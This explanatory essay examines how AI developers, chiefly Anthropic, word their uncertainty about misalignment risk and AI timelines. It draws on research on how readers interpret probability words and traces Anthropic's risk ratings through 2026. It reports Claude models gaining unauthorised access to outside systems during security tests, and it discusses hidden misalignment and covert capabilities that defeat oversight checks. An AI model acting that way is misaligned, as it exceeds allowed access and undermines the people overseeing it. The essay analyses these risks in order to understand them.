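# How AI developers state uncertainty about timelines and safety, and whether their caveats change decisions

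## What caveats are and when one should change a decision

AI companies publish claims about how safe their models are and when far more capable ones will arrive, and they usually qualify both. A caveat, or hedge, is a word, number or condition that limits the strength of such a claim. Whether a caveat gives a reader good reason to act differently depends partly on its wording and partly on what the reader has to decide.

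Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made both kinds of claim with clear caveats. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether the model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "*very low, but not completely negligible*". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be "*as little as* 1–2 years away", or "*considerably further out*" (italics added to mark the caveats). He uses "powerful AI" to mean, roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work unattended for days or weeks. Without the words in italics, Anthropic would be claiming there is no risk and Amodei would be naming a date.

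### Where the claims appear and who reads them

Safety claims appear mostly in three kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and reports the developer's tests and conclusions. It grew out of the model card, a short sheet on what a model is for and how it performs, but can be much longer. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), which compares release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, notes that the Claude 4 card runs to 124 pages. A risk report is a periodic document in which the developer argues for a rating of the catastrophic risk from its models. A safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards. Timeline claims appear in less formal writing, such as Amodei's essays, and in forecasts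 that attach dates or probabilities to an event.

Samadi lists regulators, researchers, journalists, other developers and the general public among the readers a system card has to serve. Many of them will read the claims second-hand. Fortune (2026) reported from Amodei's essay that powerful AI might come "as soon as the next one to two years", and Semafor opened its summary with "could be two years away". Neither sentence mentioned that it might come much later. Samadi similarly worries that readers of the summary scorecards in system cards may remember the label and forget the test conditions behind it. Samadi based this judgement on reading the documents and did not test readers.

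A few readers also examine risk reports very closely. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research and development was "very low". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. Such readers agree the terms of their work with the developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August 2026 edition for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

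### Five forms of caveat

The most common form of caveat is the verbal probability, a word or phrase that stands for a chance. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) use a range of them. One heading calls it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims at odds with what their developers intended) that nobody has noticed. Four supporting arguments follow, each of which reaches only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several such arguments can together support a stronger conclusion if they rest on separate evidence, but they support much less if they share a weakness. A reader could check how the probabilities combine if they were given as numbers, but has to trust the conclusion when they are given in words. Experiments on wording have also found that readers attach different numbers to such words.

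Numbers and intervals are more exact. A forecaster may give the probability of an event by a given date, a median forecast (the date equally likely to be too early or too late), or an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value, such as "80% likely to fall between 2029 and 2045". Some numerical caveats give only one bound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which sets no upper bound.

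A condition makes a claim depend on something else. Anthropic writes in the same essay that "if this trend holds", AI systems in 2027 could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. To work out how likely that is, readers also need to know how likely the trend is to hold. Suppose the trend has a 70% chance of holding, and the forecast has a 90% chance of coming true if it does. The chance that both happen is 63%. Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls and says it does not believe this is likely, which gives readers a rough idea of the first number.

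Other caveats concern the evidence rather than the event. According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based tests of automated research had begun to "saturate" and no longer registered gains in ability. Samadi describes how OpenAI presented its test results for the o1 model as a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting or longer runs might have drawn out more ability than the testers saw.

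The last form of caveat is a statement that nobody has ruled out a risk. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 considers whether someone could have tampered with the model's training, for instance by planting bad data. After describing the company's protections against such attacks, it adds that "we cannot rule them out definitively". This is a weak statement on its own, because it is equally true of a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-three risk. It matters more when a safety policy specifies what the developer must do about a risk it cannot rule out.

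### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable someone judges an event to be, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. Anthropic stated both in its pilot report, where it called the risk from Opus 4 "very low but not negligible" and said it was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment.

The stated likelihood of a risk and the strength of the evidence behind it can change separately. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. On automated research, it still judged that its models had not reached the relevant threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment", a remark that the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported.

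If one coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and another has never been tossed, 50% is a sensible estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss of either. But ten heads in a row from each coin should barely change the estimate for the first and greatly raise the estimate for the second. Low confidence in an estimate is therefore a reason to expect revisions, and often a reason to test more before doing anything irreversible.

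For rare and severe events, poor evidence also raises the likelihood. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at 0.1%, but there is a one in ten chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, nearly six times the original figure. A reader who sees "very low" in a risk report needs to know whether the developer has already included the chance of being wrong, which the phrase alone does not show.

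### Calibration, and how to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the claims given a 70% chance should come true. The usual way to grade a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)² across the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

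Consider ten invented forecasts for the coming year. Forecaster A gives 80% to five of the events and 20% to the other five. By December, four of the first group have happened and one of the second. Each of the eight forecasts that leaned the right way costs 0.2², or 0.04. Each of the two that leaned the wrong way costs 0.8², or 0.64. The total is 1.60, so the Brier score is 0.16. Two rivals forecast the same ten events:

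| Forecaster | Chance given to the first five (four happened) | Chance given to the other five (one happened) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| C | 95% | 5% | 0.18 |

B is perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten events happened, but scores worst because forecasting 50% for everything does not separate likely events from unlikely ones. C sorted the events exactly as A did but scored worse than A because of overconfidence. Ten forecasts are also too few to judge a forecaster reliably. If five independent events really do have an 80% chance each, all five will happen about a third of the time, and three or fewer will happen about a quarter of the time, so luck alone could make A look underconfident or overconfident.

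A single vague claim is much harder to check. "Very low" gives no p, and "later catastrophic outcomes" gives no date for determining o. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195*, a newsletter of November 2026, that we might get superintelligent AI researchers within a year if trends continue, then added, "We also might not." He was introducing a news round-up, not offering a forecast, but nothing that happens in that year could prove him wrong. Amodei's "as little as 1–2 years", paired with "considerably further out", can't be proved wrong either. Elsewhere in the essay he commits himself further, to a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the middle of the 2030s, the "very strong chance" will count against him, although no one will be able to say by how much.

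Putting a number on a catastrophic risk is of limited help because the number is hard to check. Suppose one analyst puts the risk for the year at 0.1% and another at 5%. The first gives a year without catastrophe a 99.9% chance and the second gives it 95%, so an uneventful year is only slight evidence for the lower estimate. To build a track record, a developer would also have to forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as how many serious incidents its monitoring will catch next quarter.

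### When a caveat should change a decision

A caveat can be well calibrated and still make no difference to what anyone should do. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for when it should, called the cost–loss rule. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparation would avoid, and p the chance of the event. Without preparation, the expected avoidable loss is p × L, so preparing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. Because L includes only avoidable loss, the size of a disaster is no reason to prepare if the preparation would not help.

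Suppose a regional government is considering a retraining scheme in case AI systems become able to do most office work. The scheme costs 5 million and takes until the end of 2028 to build. If such systems arrive before 2029, the region will suffer 100 million in losses without the scheme, all of which the scheme would have prevented. The probability threshold for building it is therefore 5/100, or 5%.

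Now suppose a forecaster gives a median date of 2032 and an 80% interval that begins in 2029, with equal chances of falling outside it at either end. That leaves a 10% chance of arrival before 2029. Waiting then costs 10 million on average, against 5 million for the scheme, so the region should build it. An official who read only the median would conclude that the region had years to spare. Another forecaster with the same median and a narrower interval might leave only a 1% chance of arrival before 2029, and then the region should wait. Because the medians are the same, the decision depends on the caveat, which here is the interval.

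Suppose the forecaster later revises the 10% to 7%. Waiting would then cost 7 million on average, which is still more than the 5 million the scheme costs, so the decision should stay the same even if newspapers report that experts have become more relaxed. A smaller revision, from 6% to 4%, would reverse the decision, because the average cost of waiting would fall to 4 million, less than the cost of the scheme.

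Real decisions are messier, and three complications matter for AI in particular:

- The party that pays for the preparation may not be the one that suffers the loss. If a company would bear only 10 million of the 100 million, its own threshold is 50% while the public's is still 5%. The same 10% caveat then tells a government to act and gives the company no financial reason to.
- The loss is uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 50 million to 500 million, the threshold lies anywhere from 10% to 1%, and arguing over the forecast may be less useful than arguing over the damage.
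- Waiting can have value of its own. If the region could learn more next year and still build the scheme in time, it might reasonably hold off even above 5%. If the loss would be ruinous or permanent, it might reasonably act below 5%, because an average is a poor guide to a bet that one can lose only once.

Under this rule, "very low" is too vague a description of catastrophic risk, because very large losses make the threshold very low too. A safeguard that costs 100 million and would avert a loss of a trillion is worth buying at any probability above 0.01%, and "very low" could mean a probability above or below that. Anthropic explained in its pilot report that it did not understand the possible pathways to harm well enough for a consensus on a precise probability. That seems a fair reason not to publish a single figure, but a weaker reason not to publish a range, since even a range spanning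 a factor of a hundred would justify the safeguard if all of it lay above 0.01%.

When the decision-maker sets the threshold also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares its findings with them. An organisation that chooses its criteria after seeing the findings can make nearly any caveat acceptable. Sometimes no decision depends on the caveat. Anthropic described the pilot as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy because it had determined that Opus 4 fell below the capability threshold for which it was developing such reports. The policy therefore required the same actions however carefully Anthropic qualified the risk.

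### Effects on belief, on intention and on action

People who say a caveat "worked" may mean one of three things. The caveat may have changed what readers believe, as when an official raises their estimate of the chance of early arrival from 3% to 8%. It may have changed what readers say they will do, as when the regional government announces a plan for a retraining scheme. Or it may have changed what they do, as when the government votes to fund the scheme and hires staff. A change in belief doesn't show that anyone will act, and an announced plan can lapse before any money is spent.

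The revision from 10% to 7% ought to change an official's belief but not the budget. People can also act before they have settled on a belief. Anthropic had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, but it released the model with stronger protections because, as Samadi recounts, it could not rule that out.

Researchers can measure a caveat's effect on belief by showing one group a claim with the caveat and another group the same claim without it, then asking both for a probability. The same design works for intentions, though people may not do what they say in a survey they would do. Effects on action are harder to measure because there is no otherwise identical company that left out the caveat. A company that publishes a warning and then delays a model might have delayed it anyway because of cost or a rival's plans. Dated documents can reduce this doubt,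 especially if the company wrote a rule beforehand that made the caveat a trigger and then cited that rule in its decision.

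## How readers turn "likely" and "low" into numbers

The most direct way to find out what a phrase such as "very unlikely" conveys is to ask people to put a number on it. Researchers have mostly done this with intelligence reports and climate assessments, but claims about AI use much of the same wording.

### How far readers differ

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds that meant. Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the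 wording, and they put the chance of an attack anywhere from about 20% to about 80%.

The board had approved a sentence without noticing that its members disagreed about what it meant. This can happen to any group that states probabilities in words, and it may have happened with Anthropic's "very low, but not completely negligible". People with quite different estimates could all have approved that phrase, and readers can't tell how much the estimates differed.

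For a companion article, David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts gave a percentage, in steps of ten, for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. The analysts agreed on "probably" and "unlikely" but not on several phrases that are common in claims about AI:

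| Expression | Analysts' most common reading | Share of analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% (answers had two peaks) | 49% |

When someone marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so the 50% for "could" and "possibly" does not always mean even odds. An analyst who thought "possibly" covered anything from 10% to 90% counted as 50%.

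The respondents also disagreed about periods of time. For "next few years", 34% chose two to five years, 30% chose two to four and 19% chose two to three. Amodei gives powerful AI a "very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years, and two readers could agree on the chance but disagree about how many years he means.

Wark ran the survey informally and thought that colleagues might have conferred, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the differences between expressions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, similarly reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

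### Drift towards 50%

Disagreement between readers would matter less if their errors cancelled out, but for the strongest words most of the errors run in one direction.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very unlikely" as below 10%, "unlikely" as below 33%, "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study of these terms that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. They collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Each participant read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

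In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. The effect was largest at the ends of the scale. Among readers who had the IPCC's definitions in a separate table, only 16% of the estimates for "very unlikely" were below 10%, and only 19% of those for "very likely" were above 90%.

Part of this drift may be arithmetic. If a writer means 3%, a reader can guess at most three points too low but up to 97 points too high, so even random misreadings will raise the average. Budescu also blames the IPCC's definitions, which he considers too narrow at the extremes. He and other colleagues based new ranges on how Americans used the words, then checked them against British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

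Readers don't always shift milder words towards 50%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the scale that American intelligence agencies use, in which "likely" means 55–80%. Participants put "likely" at 73% on average, above the range's midpoint of 67.5%. Their estimates for words at the ends of the scale did shift towards 50%, as those of Budescu's participants had, but by less.

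"Very low" belongs at the low end of the probability scale. Neither team tested that phrase, but their results suggest that many readers will take it to mean a larger risk than the developer has in mind.

### Severity and base rates

The chance readers take a word to mean also depends on the event it describes. As Ulmer and colleagues recount, psychologists found in the 1980s that people read the same expression as a higher chance when the event was common. In later experiments that held the event's frequency constant, people gave a higher chance to the more serious outcome. In one, participants thought "possible" deafness more likely than "possible" insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent.

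Politeness may explain the difference. Speakers hedge more when the news is bad, and listeners allow for that. A patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor really means "probable".

An AI catastrophe would be extremely harmful, which should raise readers' numbers, but nothing like it has happened before, which should lower them. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. How much readers adjust for politeness probably also depends on what they think of the company. They will adjust upwards if they suspect it of playing down its risks, and downwards if they suspect it of advertising how powerful its models are.

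Some evidence suggests that readers' prior opinions affect the numbers they choose. Wintle and colleagues note that readings of the climate sentences varied with ideology and with beliefs about climate change. They found no link between political orientation and best estimates for the sentences they took from intelligence reports, so the effect may be limited to subjects on which readers have already taken sides.

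If a developer calls both a minor fault and a catastrophe "unlikely", readers may infer a different probability for each, even if the developer's staff meant the same one.

### Putting a range beside the word

Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, to four versions of the same eight sentences. One group saw only the words, a second could click through to a table of definitions, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

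Everyone gave a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for the probability they thought the authors meant. The researchers then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range and the official 5–20% would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
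|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link did little because only 47% of the people who had it clicked on it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight phrases. Budescu's participants opened their table only one time in eight. Readers would probably consult a glossary at the back of a 124-page system card no more often.

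Brackets helped in the climate study too, but less. The average share of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning rose from 27% to 40%, and for "very unlikely" it doubled from 16% to 32%. Most estimates still fell outside the intended range, even though readers had the numbers in front of them. Wintle and colleagues suspect that the IPCC's overlapping ranges were part of the problem. "Likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything that counts as "very likely". Some participants may also have answered with their own beliefs about the climate rather than what the IPCC meant, which a different format would not fix.

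### "Could" and "as early as"

A writer may choose "could" for reasons other than its probability. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed 50 online participants a chart of how long a set of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. Most of the batteries lasted a middling time, and few reached either extreme. The participants then completed the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". In this task and two similar ones, about three-quarters chose the highest value. In earlier experiments of this kind, the highest value had a chance of only 5–10%.

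The researchers had also asked 43 students what chance a speaker had in mind when saying it was "possible" that a battery would last three hours. Their average answer was 53%. People therefore use "possible" for outcomes at the far end of the range, but hear it as roughly even odds.

*It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) tested how people use and understand "can" in projections of warming and sea-level rise, in five experiments in Norwegian and English. Participants used "can" for the highest values in a projection, however improbable, and believed that outcomes described this way had a substantial chance of happening. The same pattern held for "could", "may" and "possible". *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkukova, 2013) had already found it for "can".

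Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2027 and gives a median date of 2034. "Human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027" is a natural and accurate description of the early end of that forecast. A reader who takes "could" to mean even odds will put the chance at 50%, ten times the forecaster's estimate. Under the cost–loss rule, that reader will make every preparation with a threshold between 5% and 50%, though the forecast supports none of them.

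The experiments tested hours and degrees, so applying their findings to dates is an extrapolation. "As early as" may also warn some readers that the date is an extreme. But readers can't rely on that, because writers also use such phrases for outcomes they consider fairly likely. Amodei, for example, used "as little as 1–2 years" for a period in which he saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI. Stating the probability of the early date would remove the doubt. Juanchich and colleagues found that the preference for extreme outcomes disappeared when they replaced the words with numerical probabilities.

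Kent noticed another ambiguity in "could". Analysts used it both for events that might happen and for abilities, as in "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar, even when they had no evidence that anyone was developing one. "This model could help someone build a weapon" may likewise describe what the model can do in a test or forecast that someone will use it that way.

### When a language model chooses the phrase

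People also use language models to draft and summarise documents about risk, so a model may have chosen the word a reader sees. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how well nine models turn numbers into words. They gave each model sets of 100 simulated estimates, for example of the chance of a catastrophic flood. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

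The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, and deducted points for phrases a model never used. They call this calibration, although it differs from a forecaster's calibration. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. Compared with published scales, all nine models tended to overstate likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one percentage point on average.

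The models did much worse at describing certainty. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40. Most mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were tightly clustered or more scattered. Giving them the summary statistics directly did not help.

The test partly explains the low scores. For an event with a chance of about 50%, even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. "Completely uncertain" would have been an odd description of any of them, yet models that never used the phrase lost points. When the researchers scored the models on the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57. Most of the other models were small, and none had to summarise a real document.

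If models do blur differences in confidence when they summarise, readers could miss an important change in a risk report. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic kept its conclusion about automated research but held it with less confidence.

### The case for words

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that putting odds on words was a mistake. One accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Kent partly agreed. He had begun with 11 phrases, each with its own odds, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and settled on five broad bands.

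Ulmer and colleagues likewise warn that numbers can imply precision that nobody has, and that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. The experiments in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* suggest that speakers choose words for much the same reason. Participants tended to use words when they lacked knowledge, and numbers when the uncertainty was about how outcomes were distributed. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers made both kinds of uncertainty equally precise. Developers' preference for words is understandable, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count.

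The objection is weaker against a range than against a single figure, as with Anthropic's pilot report. In both the climate and the intelligence experiments, the numbers in brackets were ranges, and readers understood the authors better without the authors having to claim more precision. Budescu recommends printing a range beside every term and letting authors narrow it when the evidence is good enough.

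Report writers can get used to putting numbers beside their verbal judgements. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that did so from 2004 to 2011. The staff resisted at first because percentages might look like scientific calculations, but they came to accept the practice, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

Most existing scales are too coarse for very small risks, so a developer could not adopt one unchanged. The lowest band in Kent's table, "almost certainly not", ran from about 2% to 12%. A 2% risk of catastrophe and a 0.001% risk require very different precautions, so a developer would need several bands below 1%.

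Probability words can also imply a recommendation. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. Kent had seen the problem in practice. He thought a 30% chance of something important was highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" would sound much more dismissive than the analyst intended. Similarly, a reader asked to put a number on "very low" might guess 10%, but still conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

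Collins and Mandel's results also suggest that developers have a reason to avoid numbers. Forecasters who gave a low probability gained more credibility from words than from numbers if the forecast proved accurate, and the reverse if it proved inaccurate. A claim that catastrophe is very unlikely will look accurate in most years, so a company concerned with its credibility may do better with words. Printing a range beside "very low" would keep the reassurance and let readers judge whether the number justified it.

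## Anthropic's risk reports: from "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its own models might act on misaligned aims and contribute to a catastrophe. Its stated reason was greater uncertainty rather than a stronger case that the models were dangerous. That explanation makes the change harder to interpret. A series of ratings from one company should be easier to interpret than a single one, because a higher rating should show that the company sees more risk even if nobody outside it knows what chance "very low" stands for.

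### One rating in six documents

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for a requirement that did not yet apply to any of Anthropic's models. They called it a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk meets a target set in advance.

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. It had committed to writing one for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what each model could do. Anthropic issued its first company-wide risk report the same month and updated the assessment in April for a stronger model, Mythos Preview. It rated the risk again in June, in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and published the second company-wide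 report in August.

| Date | Document | Main models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report | Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Company-wide report | Opus 4.6 | "very low" |
| April 2026 | Update | Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
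| June 2026 | System card | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | "remains that risk is low" |
| August 2026 | Company-wide report | Mythos 5, Model 2 | "low" |

In April Anthropic recorded an increase in risk but still described it as "very low", so anyone who tracked only the label would have missed this first increase.

Anthropic also edited the text around the April rating, but left the wording of the rating itself unchanged. In the 7 April version, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low, and that it believed it had "an achievable path to doing so". In a later version, it claimed only an achievable path "to significant improvement", and only for the alignment failures it had already identified. This is a weaker claim, because risks can improve significantly and still not be low.

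The June system card is harder to explain because Anthropic wrote that the risk "remains" low after a run of "very low" ratings. Anthropic was most likely using "low" in two ways, as the grade just above "very low" and as a general description that includes it. The April text fits the general sense, since Anthropic hoped to "keep risks low" when it had just rated them "very low". The August rating would look like a rise to a reader who compared it with February's, as Axios did, but not to one who took the June card literally.

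What Anthropic was rating also changed. The pilot dealt mainly with Opus 4, and the August report with two much more capable models. The relevant chapter was called "Sabotage" in February and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. The ratings show only roughly how Anthropic's view developed, because they did not measure the same thing each time.

### Why the August rating moved

Axios reported that Anthropic pointed to recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

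The incidents did not overturn Anthropic's detailed case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz follows Anthropic's claims to the conclusion that the risk they cover is "very low". He reports that Anthropic chose "low" anyway because its overall uncertainty had increased and it preferred to be cautious. Its rating therefore reflects both how likely it thought harm was and how confident it was.

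Suppose "very low" means a chance below 0.1% and "low" means 0.1% to 1%. An analyst's main argument implies a risk of 0.05%, but the risk is 5% if that argument contains a serious error.

- In February the analyst sees a 0.5% chance of such an error. The overall risk is 0.995 × 0.05% + 0.005 × 5%, or about 0.07%, which is "very low".
- In August the analyst has had some surprises and sees a 5% chance of an error. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.3%, which is "low".

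The main argument gives 0.05% both times, and almost all of the August figure comes from the possibility that it is wrong.

A single rating that combines the estimated risk with uncertainty about the tests is the right one for deciding whether to pay for a safeguard, but it doesn't show readers why the rating changed. The move to "low" could mean that Anthropic had found a more dangerous model, or that it had found its tests less reliable. The first would call for fixing or restricting the model, and the second for better tests. Similarly, a later report could return to "very low" without the models having become any safer.

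Anthropic has also stated its confidence separately from its risk rating. In April, it rated the catastrophic risk from novel chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Mythos Preview as "low with substantial uncertainty", according to the blogger harshitrathod (2026). In August, it rated the risk from automated research in much the same way.

The August report's "low" rating for misalignment therefore already allows for extra doubt, while another "low" rating has the doubt stated separately. A reader who raises both ratings to be safe will count the doubt about misalignment twice.

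A developer can also change a rating after finding that it rested on a mistake. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company discovered an eleven-month gap in that protection, from May 2025 to April 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic then retroactively revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The February rating for those weapons was based on a safeguard that was partly missing. Analysts should allow for this kind of error in advance, and the gap is some evidence that Anthropic allowed for too little error in its February ratings.

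### How the graded claims combine

Whether Anthropic's arguments supported "very low" depends on how they fit together. In February, Anthropic put its claims under headings such as "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment". In August, it graded them, saying that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Readers can now see how much weight Anthropic puts on each step.

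The risk report has a section defining when misalignment counts as "known", "severe" or "pervasive", which Mowshowitz goes through term by term. None of the definitions he lists gives a percentage for "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "low".

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after mitigation. Most of its argument concerns three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that would show up across a broad range of situations (pervasive), and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular ones (context-dependent). For each kind, it multiplies three factors:

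risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that mitigation fails to prevent

Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It does not rate the middle factor for this kind of misalignment in any of its eight main claims, so the worst-case assumption is that a catastrophe follows whenever mitigation fails.

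One reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%. Mitigation then fails 25% of the time, and the risk is 1% × 25%, or 0.25%. Another reader takes the phrases to mean 10% and 55%. Mitigation then fails 45% of the time, and the risk is 10% × 45%, or 4.5%, which is 18 times the first reader's figure. Both readings are plausible, since the IPCC's definition of "very unlikely" covers 0% to 10%.

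The gap widens further if they also disagree about the middle factor. Suppose the first reader thinks such misalignment would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time without mitigation, and the second thinks 50%. Their answers become 0.025% and 2.25%, which differ by a factor of 90 because their disagreements multiply.

Mowshowitz objects to the mitigation step in this part of the argument, because he doubts that Anthropic would mitigate pervasive misalignment it had not noticed. The argument depends on how often mitigation works when detection has already failed, which is probably less often than it works in general. Anthropic may have made some allowance for this, since it claims only "somewhat likely" here, against "likely" for the other two kinds.

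Anthropic gives four arguments for "very unlikely", each with its own estimate: its experience with earlier models ("unlikely"), experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial ("somewhat unlikely"), the training that these particular models received ("somewhat unlikely") and its alignment assessment, a set of tests and reviews for misaligned behaviour ("unlikely"). It would be a mistake to multiply these probabilities as if they belonged to four events that must all happen, because all four are estimates for the same event.

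Suppose experience with earlier models suggests that 200 of 1,000 models are severely misaligned, which matches the 20% that Wark's analysts most often gave for "unlikely". Two further checks each expose three-quarters of the misaligned models that reach them and pass every sound one. The first check leaves 50 misaligned models undetected, and the second leaves about 12. Roughly 812 models pass both checks, and about 1.5% of them are misaligned, few enough to count as "very unlikely".

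The result depends on the checks failing independently. Suppose instead that they share a weakness: 40 of the 200 misaligned models have strong covert capabilities, Anthropic's term for the ability to undermine the oversight it relies on, and all 40 pass both checks. If 10 of the other 160 also pass, then 850 models pass in total and 50 of them, or 5.9%, are misaligned, which is about four times the risk without the shared weakness.

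Anthropic says only that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, it also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had such capabilities. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance has reason to doubt that those claims can establish a very small risk, however many arguments Anthropic lists for them.

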